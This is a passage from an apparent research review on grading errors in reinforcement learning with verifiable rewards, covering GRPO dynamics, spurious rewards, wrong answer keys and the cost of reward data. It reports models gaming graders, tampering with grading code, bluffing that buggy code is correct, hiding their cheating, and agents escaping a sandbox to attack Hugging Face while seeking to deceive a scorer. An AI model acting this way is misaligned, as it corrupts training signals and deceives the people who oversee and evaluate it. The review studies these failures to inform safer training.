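*J* alone is a good guide for tasks of middling difficulty, but at the extremes the kind of error matters too. False positives do the most damage on hard tasks, and false negatives on easy ones. At a pass rate of 5%, 100 attempts include five correct ones. The judge accepts about four of these, along with 32 of the 95 wrong attempts, so most of the attempts it rewards are wrong. The rule checker accepts four or five correct attempts and no wrong ones. At a pass rate of 95%, however, about ten of the 15 attempts the rule checker rejects are correct.

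False positives can also make an impossible task look useful for training. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task it can't solve, and the judge accepts each with probability 0.336. About 96% of the time, the group will contain both accepted and rejected attempts. Dynamic sampling would keep these groups, even though the differences in their grades carry no information about the task.

False negatives can have the opposite effect by hiding a useful task. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on hard maths problems with eight rollouts each, and compared the rule checker's grades with those of stronger judges. Early in training, the rule checker found no correct attempt on about 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the judges. So the model had solved about three in ten of the seemingly hopeless problems at least once. The checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average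 throughout the run, but fewer usable problems were lost later in training.

### Slower learning or backward learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the effect of *J* through a whole training run. In their simplest model, an attempt at a question is either right or wrong, and GRPO shifts probability between the two. In terms of the pass rate *p*, their result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma_q}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

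where *η* is the learning rate and *σ_q* is the standard deviation of the grades. Every factor except *J* is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. If *J* is positive, the pass rate rises toward 100%. If *J* is zero, the pass rate has no tendency to move either way. If *J* is negative, it falls toward zero, because wrong attempts now earn more than right ones.

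On this account, a grader with a *J* of 0.5 slows training but doesn't change where it ends. The slowdown can still be severe near the end. If the grader produces any false negatives, the share of wrong attempts eventually falls in inverse proportion to training time, rather than to its square. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold then takes about ten times as long, instead of about three times. This happens because GRPO strongly amplifies a rare failure when all the other attempts get the same grade, and mistaken rejections prevent that.

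Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping some of the test results. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, but the runs were too short to show that every positive *J* leads to the same final accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the clean run scored 20.8. Runs with a *J* of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Because of this slower learning, a developer with a fixed budget would end up with a worse model.

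The theory also assumes that errors are independent of what the model wrote, but real errors cluster. If the model writes its answer as an inequality in all eight attempts at a question and the key has an interval, a rule-based checker may reject all eight, and the model learns nothing from that question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures within groups of eight, though part of this may reflect the difficulty of the questions. A false-negative rate of 10% could therefore weaken the signal slightly on every question or remove it entirely on some.

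### Gains from wrong and random rewards

One well-known experiment seems to contradict this theory. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gains on MATH-500 in percentage points:

| Reward given for | Gain |
|---|---|
| Matching the right answer | 29.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
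| Using the expected format | 13.8 |

Random rewards have a *J* of zero, so they should have taught the model nothing. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in the revised version they attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a word at 90% never reaches the limit because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Random updates can therefore strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and the share of its answers that do this rose from 65% to over 90%. Two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from random rewards.

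*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is and doesn't act as a substitute signal. The effect isn't unique to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the score of an OLMo 2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though its training prompts contained only a maths instruction followed by random tokens. Some of Qwen's gain may come from test questions it had already seen. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards*, among other papers, and a starting score that is too low would make any gain look larger.

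Whatever the mechanism, random grades produced 21 of the 29 points gained with correct grades. This matches the one-example experiments, where much of the gain came from drawing out abilities the model already had. The remaining 8 or so points are a better measure of what accurate grading contributes than the full 29.

### Truly wrong answer keys

The result for wrong answers has a different problem, because many of the answers were right. Shao and colleagues had taken them from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own attempts at training problems, using attempts that had been graded as wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 20 and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the grader had rejected an equivalent form of the listed answer.

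To clean the set, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. They compared the supposedly wrong answers to these lists, first using a rule checker and then GPT-5 as a judge. They also inspected samples by hand and found no errors in the last sample of 100. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. With truly wrong keys, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another school maths contest. It did no better than a model rewarded only for the expected format. So wrong keys can still raise a score by teaching a model to complete its answers properly, but Zhu and Kang found no sign that such keys teach it to reason. The model trained on wrong keys also solved fewer problems than the untrained one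 when both had several tries at each.

The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. "Destructive" is a strong word for the lower end of that range, since a maths set with 10% wrong keys would still be quite useful. With 50% of keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO that might have handled the errors better. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. One of the five, Cai and colleagues' correction for noisy grades, failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate.

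*J* doesn't explain these results well. With a truly wrong key, the grader rejects every right attempt, so *b* is 1 and *J* equals −*a*. If the key is a mistake the model often makes, *a* is large and *J* is clearly negative. If the key is a random number, the model will almost never match it, so *J* is close to zero. Random keys should therefore do less harm, but Zhu and Kang found that they did more. With random whole numbers as keys, the model fell between 6.7 and 27.8 points below its untrained level. One possible reason is that a lucky match in a group of failures gets a very large advantage, so the few updates strongly reinforce guessing. The theory describes the average update and leaves out the effect of these rare matches.

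Zhu and Kang's other experiment is more relevant to ordinary practice because its errors arose naturally. They drew 600 tasks from BIRD, a widely used collection in which a model turns an English question into a database query. The grader runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. One researcher proposed corrections to each faulty task, and another checked them. They corrected 372 of the 600 tasks, or 62%.

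They trained five models on the original tasks and on the corrected ones, then tested them on a separate set that another organisation had corrected. Training on the originals lowered scores by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The models had between 32 billion and 685 billion weights, so the damage isn't limited to the small models used in most such studies. Cai and colleagues' correction didn't reliably help here either. The grader worked as intended, so errors in the answer keys were enough on their own to cause the loss.

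### Why some runs tolerate errors

In other experiments, models have tolerated far more noise. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the grades on 40% of the questions, and 75.9% when they left the grades alone. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the type of error. When a researcher reverses the grades on a question, every wrong answer earns a reward, so the model has no particular mistake to learn. In Zhu and Kang's maths experiment, the wrong key was a specific answer the model already tended to give. The model earned 149% more reward on these keys than on correct ones because it could match them by repeating its own mistakes.

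Smaller differences in how errors are distributed can also matter. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping up to 15% of grades a whole group at a time lowered performance by less than two points, while flipping 10% of individual grades lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. This is probably because a group of eight failures is still unanimous when every grade is flipped, so it has no effect. If only one grade flips, the group becomes mixed, and the wrong attempt gets the same +2.65 advantage as a real success would. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) adds that overall error rates explain training well when the errors are random, but not when they follow a pattern that a model can learn to trigger.

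Tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the model and the subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles while corrupting up to 90% of the labels. Qwen models tolerated these errors well in maths and science, which their pretraining had covered heavily. Qwen on graph puzzles and Llama on maths did worse on new problems once half or more of the labels were wrong. Llama's reward during training hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose, which suggests that it was memorising the labels.

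Rahman and colleagues trace this difference to whether a model's written steps logically support its final answer. Llama often reached the rewarded answer through steps that didn't justify it. To test this, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked reasoning, which made it much more tolerant of wrong labels. Further pretraining on maths strengthened the effect, but fine-tuning on the final solutions alone didn't increase tolerance. This is good evidence that tolerance comes from earlier training and isn't a fixed trait of a model family.

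Published results probably understate how much grading errors harm models other than Qwen. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. In one of the few comparisons between models, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the grades were flipped. Those grades had a *J* of 0.4, which should only have slowed training.

The effect of grading errors also depends on the training setup. A penalty for drifting from the reference copy pulls the model back equally hard whether or not the grades are accurate, while errors weaken the pull toward right answers. The two forces then balance at a lower pass rate, and further training doesn't close the gap. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain a study with a drift penalty, a fixed budget and no clipping, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In a short test, restoring clipping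 recovered about 6 points.

### More attempts or a better grader

If random errors only weaken the signal, a developer could try to average them out with more attempts. The signal shrinks in proportion to *J*, while the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of attempts, so keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly 1/*J*² times as many attempts on tasks of middling difficulty. That is 1.25 times as many for the MATH-500 rule checker and four times as many for the language-model judge, and it would be 25 times as many at a *J* of 0.2.

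In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more attempts per problem (rollouts) make up for wrong grades. They trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on grade-school maths, flipping between 0% and 50% of the grades in each direction and using 8 to 32 rollouts per problem. More rollouts helped at every level of noise but didn't fully make up for the wrong grades. On their fitted curve for the larger model, going from 8 rollouts to 32 adds about 7 points, while flipping 40% of the grades in both directions subtracts about 18.

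Mitsuhashi and colleagues report results in their appendix suggesting that a large increase in computing power can make up for poor grading, although they conclude that the two are not interchangeable. The larger model did better with 64 rollouts and 30% of grades flipped than with 4 rollouts and perfect grades, and the smaller model did so even with 40% flipped. This took 16 times as many rollouts, and four rollouts is a weak baseline because so few groups of that size have mixed grades.

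They also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but the two have almost the same effect in their fitted curve. With no false positives, accuracy on the curve even rises until 27% of right answers are rejected, probably an artefact of fitting a simple curve to one run per setting. In Rad and colleagues' code experiment, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives at the same *J*. On balance, neither kind of error is clearly worse, which is consistent with the table of update sizes.

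Correcting a grader's natural errors can improve the trained model. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a rule checker, then repeated the run with a small language model that rechecked every answer the rule checker had rejected. The average score on six maths tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. Longer training with the rule checker alone didn't close the gap. In science, where the rule checker rejected over half of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

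Xu and colleagues obtained a similar gain with less compute by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5 and added only 6% to the time per training step. But a more accurate grader doesn't always help this much. Gupta and Joshi also report that xVerify, a trained judge, was far more accurate than a rule checker on a fixed set of answers but raised the score of the model trained with it by only 0.8 points. Rechecking with a language model also introduces that model's own false positives, which are much more harmful if the model being trained learns to trigger them.

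## Grading errors that a model learns to exploit

A random grading error doesn't teach a model anything it can repeat. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten by chance, the wrong answers it accepts have nothing in common for training to reinforce. An error is much more dangerous when it depends on something the model controls, such as a phrase or a format. When the model happens to use that phrase or format, it earns a reward, and the update makes the model more likely to use it again.

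Suppose a share *f* of attempts contain the trigger and earn a reward with probability *q*, while the other attempts earn one with probability *p*. The mean reward in a large group is *fq* + (1 − *f*)*p*, so attempts with the trigger beat the mean on average by

$$(1-f)(q-p)$$

This is positive whenever *q* is larger than *p*. If the grader always accepts the trigger, *q* is 1, and training keeps increasing how often the model uses it until the model either uses it every time or solves every task without it. The incentive is strongest on hard tasks, where *p* is low.

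As the trigger spreads, the grader's false-positive rate can rise from 1% to 100%, lowering *J* from nearly 1 to zero or below. A grader could therefore pass an audit before training and still ruin the run later. Gupta and Joshi note that almost every published error rate was measured on a fixed set of answers, not on the changing answers of a model in training.

### Flaws planted in an arithmetic grader

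The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* measured this effect by adding flaws to a perfect grader. Researchers at ETH Zurich trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate these without limit and knows every answer, so the team could track true accuracy alongside the flawed reward. This is the percentage of new sums each model got right with one attempt:

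| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect grader | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

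Qwen lost about 3 points when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 points when it rewarded a single word. When the rewarded word was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and then made up its output. Rewarding "Certainly" did less damage because the models could write it before sound arithmetic. But once nearly every attempt received a reward, the grades within each group were nearly all the same and the models stopped learning. Rejecting a common format did little harm because the models could stop using it.

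The team then trained OLMo separately on each of 51 short phrases, with a grader that accepted anything containing the phrase. The outcome depended on how often the model used the phrase before training and on whether responses with the phrase tended to be right. To measure the link with correctness, the team took the average advantage that a perfect grader would give those responses, which it calls the conditional advantage. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

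| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |

Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" was similarly linked to wrong answers, but it was less common, and the model stopped using it while learning the arithmetic. The phrases linked to right answers became more common and stalled training at around 70%.

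Gupta and Joshi summarise this condition as the starting frequency multiplied by the conditional advantage. Both factors matter, but the four examples don't fit a simple product, since their final accuracies are 2%, 89%, 72% and 68% when ordered from the most negative product to the most positive. The experiment also covered only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of responses, so it can't show what happens with a flaw that a model triggers once in ten thousand attempts.

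The same flaw can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally under that grader. The flaw also did almost no harm to the original two models when it worked only half the time. The inequality above suggests that this is because honest attempts earn more reward than such an exploit once the pass rate exceeds about 50%. When the flaw worked 80% of the time, Qwen headed toward collapse at first but began to recover after about 100 steps.

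Using a perfect grader on one step in ten also mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on half the steps. That would be expensive if the accurate grader were a human expert. The task was simple and the flaws were artificial, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other tasks. However, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern.

### Flaws that nobody planted

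Language-model judges have similar weaknesses without anyone planting them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to approve generic phrases that introduce a line of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94.26% of the model's outputs were a single stock opening phrase.

The study found that nearly empty responses and generic openings fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But a low average offers limited protection, because a model in training can exploit a single phrase that works.

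Whether a model finds such a flaw can depend on luck. In another study in the survey, ten training runs on maths problems used the same type of judge but different random seeds, and five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

A grader that is more accurate on a fixed test can still be exploited during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge that wrote out its reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in training learned to exploit this judge, and its reward and true accuracy diverged at around step 450. A grader that only classified answers remained reliable.

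In software tasks, the flaw may be in the environment. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model can look up a published solution or read later versions of the code. An environment may also let the model alter the program that grades it. In one such experiment, described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the small model Phi-4-mini eventually cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks.

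Not every false positive has such consequences. In another experiment, incomplete tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20. The model had probably not learned to write wrong programs that the tests would reliably accept.

### Proof checkers and compilers

Using graders that are hard to fool, such as compilers and proof checkers, doesn't fully solve this problem, because they can enforce only what someone has formally specified. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey which argues that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking, since a model can't trick these checkers. This is mostly right about the checkers themselves. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match the intended problem. Similarly, a compiler checks that a program follows the rules of a language, not that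 it does what the user wanted.

A logic benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's survey shows how a model can exploit this gap. The task is to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the grader was written to check only whether the submitted rule produces the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

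Software tests have the same weakness. In an audit of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker produced a code change that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks. The tests ran correctly but didn't cover everything the fix was supposed to do. Formal checking is still a major improvement over a judge's opinion because it leaves fewer places for errors. The remaining work is to write the specification and keep the model from tampering with the grader.

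### The cost of closing loopholes

Finding and fixing exploitable grading errors is one reason good reward data is expensive. The builders who told Barber and Denain that resistance to exploitation was their top priority also said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". A builder has to run capable models on a task, work out which successes are real, repair the grader and try again. A stronger model may then find a loophole that the earlier ones missed.

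Repairing a grader can also make it reject correct work. In the SWE-bench audit, when language models wrote new tests to close the loopholes, 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. A builder therefore has to check that the repaired grader still accepts good work, including valid solutions that differ from the reference.

Exploits are difficult to find. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable for detecting them. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in a set of terminal and coding tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This allows exploits of the planted loopholes to be counted reliably, but a builder still has to find the accidental loopholes.

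### How often current models cheat

Barber and Denain reported that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year. The latest test results still vary greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports more of the results, including the highest rate. These are some of the 20 models tested:

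| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little. But sampling error can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

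Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file another team was using. The agent did what was literally asked but harmed the people it was supposed to help, which isn't quite the same as fooling a grader in training. The results therefore show how finished models behave but don't measure how many of their training rewards were wrong.

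In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported cheating by all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cybersecurity tests. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), gives cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1% and adds that the models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to find cheating may have missed some cases.

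### Effects on other behaviour

Anthropic found that models that learned reward hacking in training later showed more serious misalignment, according to Faisal. If this holds widely, a flawed coding grader could make a model less trustworthy in tasks unrelated to coding, and a developer watching only the coding scores would miss it.

Faisal also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents were pursuing a high score, but the incident does not show whether flawed training rewards caused their behaviour.

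*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on bluffing. It studies models that have to decide whether a Python function is correct. A model can report a bug and give an input that makes the function fail, which a program can confirm. It can also call the function correct, but no set of tests can fully confirm that, because tests can miss bugs.

In this experiment, the grader pays *b* whenever the model calls a function correct, without checking, and *r* for a bug report with a working example. On a buggy function, the bluff always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* only if the example works, which happens with probability *p*. Honesty therefore pays better on average when

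$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

This extends the earlier comparison between an exploit and honest work to rewards of different sizes. One of the code models gave working examples in 73.5% of its bug reports before RL. For honesty to earn at least as much reward on average as the exploit, *r* would have to be at least 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times *b*. By this rule, training with equal rewards would push the model to call buggy programs correct, even though it could usually prove they were wrong.

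Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings covering logic puzzles, code and maths problems where the model could earn a safe reward by answering "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time. The full theory adds a term for correct programs. Rewarding the model for calling these programs correct also encourages it to call buggy ones correct, so runs just above the threshold can become less honest before they recover.

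Honesty can also recover in runs just below the threshold if the model improves quickly enough. In one logic-puzzle setting with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because training raised the model's success rate. In four control runs, the grader rewarded honest answers at random, with the same initial average reward. Honesty collapsed in all four because better answers did not increase the reward.

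Rewarding honest reports much more heavily creates a different problem. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In one of the logic-puzzle settings, starting with a high reward for honest reports and lowering it later worked better. The model stayed at least 67% honest at the lower ratio. When the same model was trained at that ratio from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was still at most 47% after 160 steps.

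"Bluffing" seems a fair description, at least for the simpler logic puzzles. After honesty collapsed on those puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before RL could still identify the right answer. However, the models were small, and the code grader was designed to reward every claim of correctness. A real grader would run some tests first, so it would reward bluffing only on bugs those tests missed.

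## Is reward data the limiting input?

Exhausted tasks and wrong grades can hold back a single training run. Whether they also limit AI progress in general depends partly on what "bottleneck" means, since people use the word for three different situations:

- Developers have used nearly all the suitable tasks, and nobody can make many more.
- Developers can get new tasks, but more slowly than they add computing power.
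- A developer would gain more by spending its next dollar on tasks than on chips, researchers or anything else.

A developer could have more tasks than it can use and still gain most from buying better tasks, so evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

The argument that reward data is the bottleneck has four premises:

1. Training needs tasks that the current model sometimes solves and that a grader scores correctly.
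2. Models use up such tasks as they improve.
3. Making new ones takes scarce skill and careful checking.
4. Computing power can't replace them.

The evidence is strongest that training needs effective, correctly graded tasks. GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group gets the same grade, and Zhu and Kang found that wrong answer keys harmed models with up to 685 billion weights. Some evidence also suggests that extra computing power is a poor substitute for such tasks. In NVIDIA's experiments, new tasks improved maths with far less computing power than extra attempts at old ones did, and in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' tests, extra attempts only partly made up for wrong grades. But both results come from very small models.

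It is less certain how quickly the leading models use up tasks and how hard it is to make more. Most of the evidence comes from companies that either keep their training sets secret or sell tasks.

### Whether tasks are running out

Three quarters of NVIDIA's old tasks were no longer effective for its 1.5B model. But as a model improves, it also starts to solve tasks that used to be too hard. One person told Barber and Denain that a lab might want some tasks with a pass rate of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable after some training. Several others wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that nobody has solved may be impossible.

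The interviews also suggest that a lab might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of 16 attempts still include both passes and failures, so the model could still learn from the task. A lab that drops it presumably has more useful tasks available. The evidence is a single remark, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that labs have almost run out of tasks.

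Raw material for software tasks is still plentiful. According to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), SWE-rebench, an automatically built collection, drew 21,336 tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes in 30,000 repositories. That is about one task for every 21 changes, roughly twice the yield of the original SWE-bench. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each candidate, the kind of step at which most of SWE-bench's candidates had failed. DeepSeek-AI trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, about three times the number of bug-fixing tasks it had used for R1.

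Developers are also looking for material that was never public. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups just for their private code. According to Huxiu's industry report *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), the Chinese data company Humanlaya looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 employees at their peak. It wants their emails, chats and business records so that it can rebuild a working company in simulation. This could mean that easily obtained material is running short, or that private records are better for teaching models office work.

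In experimental science, grading can be the bottleneck. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biology experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, whereas checking 64 attempts at a coding task costs very little. At $500 per experiment, grading 64 attempts would cost $32,000. Developers can try ideas in a simulator first, but they still need real experiments to check whether the simulator is right.

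### How fast developers can make more

OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power for o3's reasoning training as for that of o1, which came out only four months earlier. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that growth at this pace might last about a year, until reasoning training used as much computing power as the largest training runs. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training in general. Epoch AI also warned that scaling could stall if developers couldn't find, write or generate enough varied problems.

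Four times as much computing power doesn't necessarily require four times as many tasks, because attempts are also getting longer. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, cite growth in transcript length of about fivefold a year. If computing power grew fourfold a year, transcripts grew fivefold, and each token took the same amount of computing power, a developer could run 20% fewer attempts each year. It would then need longer and harder tasks rather than more of them. Both growth rates are rough, but they suggest that the number of tasks is a poor measure of whether supply is keeping up.

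Long, hard tasks also take the most work to build and check. One founder told Barber and Denain that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck that people see". The founder said finding experts wasn't especially hard, but managing them and controlling quality was. A researcher at one of the newer labs said it was hard to find people who could oversee the work, which includes making sure contractors aren't just using language models.

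By late 2026, finding experts had also become difficult for at least one large vendor, Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI labs. Its vice-president, Chirag Mahapatra, told Huxiu that being a good Python programmer was no longer enough. Mercor now also has to see how the programmer gets different tools to work together inside a customer-management system.

Skilled people are also expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that share, a $2,000 task would pay for about three hours and 20 minutes of a $400-an-hour lawyer's time. In that time, the lawyer would have to write the task,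 an expected solution and the grading criteria, and Huxiu reports that some tasks have more than a hundred criteria.

Still, supply is growing quickly. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments by January 2026. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in the whole of 2025, and its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Revenue is only an indirect measure of useful tasks, since it also rises when experts charge more.

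Mercor estimates that labs have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, but it has an interest in convincing its customers to buy more. The interviews with builders are better evidence because the builders explain what slows production. The interviews support the claim that good tasks are slow to make, but not the claim that supply is falling further behind computing power.

### What labs pay for tasks

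Prices vary widely with the type of product. These are some that people in the industry have reported:

| Product | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| An unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A high-quality copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
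| A record of a user's actions (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440 | Huxiu |
| A full record of how someone did a piece of work (China) | about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500 | Huxiu |

A lab that wants a task or environment exclusively pays four or five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell it to others. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

These are small sums for a leading lab. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, but 300 at $20,000 each would cost only $6 million. One model-training team told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good records are enough to make a model quite strong in a narrow field. At the table's prices for records of users' actions, 10,000 records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

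Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Spent entirely on individual tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them, compared with about 88,000 in R1's whole training set. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The two companies differ in size, but the gap is large enough that computing power clearly costs labs much more than environments do.

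Later figures also show a large gap, although they cover broader categories. Mercor earned about $560 million from AI developers in the first half of 2026, about 91% of its revenue, for training data and evaluations combined. In the same six months, Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's sales to all of its AI-lab customers were therefore about 6% of one lab's spending on computing and infrastructure, which probably also includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

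The six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with US data companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That figure includes spending on data for uses other than reinforcement learning.

Tasks can be important even if they take a small share of spending. If a lab could move money freely between chips and tasks, it would do so until an extra dollar bought the same amount of progress from either. Neither would then be the bottleneck, even if chips took 95% of the budget. Tasks can remain the best use of an extra dollar only if something other than money limits how many good ones a lab can get. One founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality was what limited their company's revenue. If that is typical, labs would like to spend more on tasks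 than they can.

Spending on vendors also leaves out data work inside the labs. Someone familiar with DeepSeek-AI told Huxiu that about 90% of its researchers work on data. An algorithm researcher said that developing a new algorithm and proving it works takes a lot of time and money, while better data brings results sooner. This is the most direct evidence that an extra dollar or hour of a researcher's time is best spent on data, but it comes from anonymous sources and covers all kinds of data, not just reward data.

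Buyers have also become more selective. Huxiu reports that labs now calculate the return on their purchases, run experiments to see what a dataset contributed, and stop buying from vendors whose data turns out to be messy. This suggests that the shortage of good tasks isn't severe enough to make labs buy bad ones.

### How much computing power a task uses

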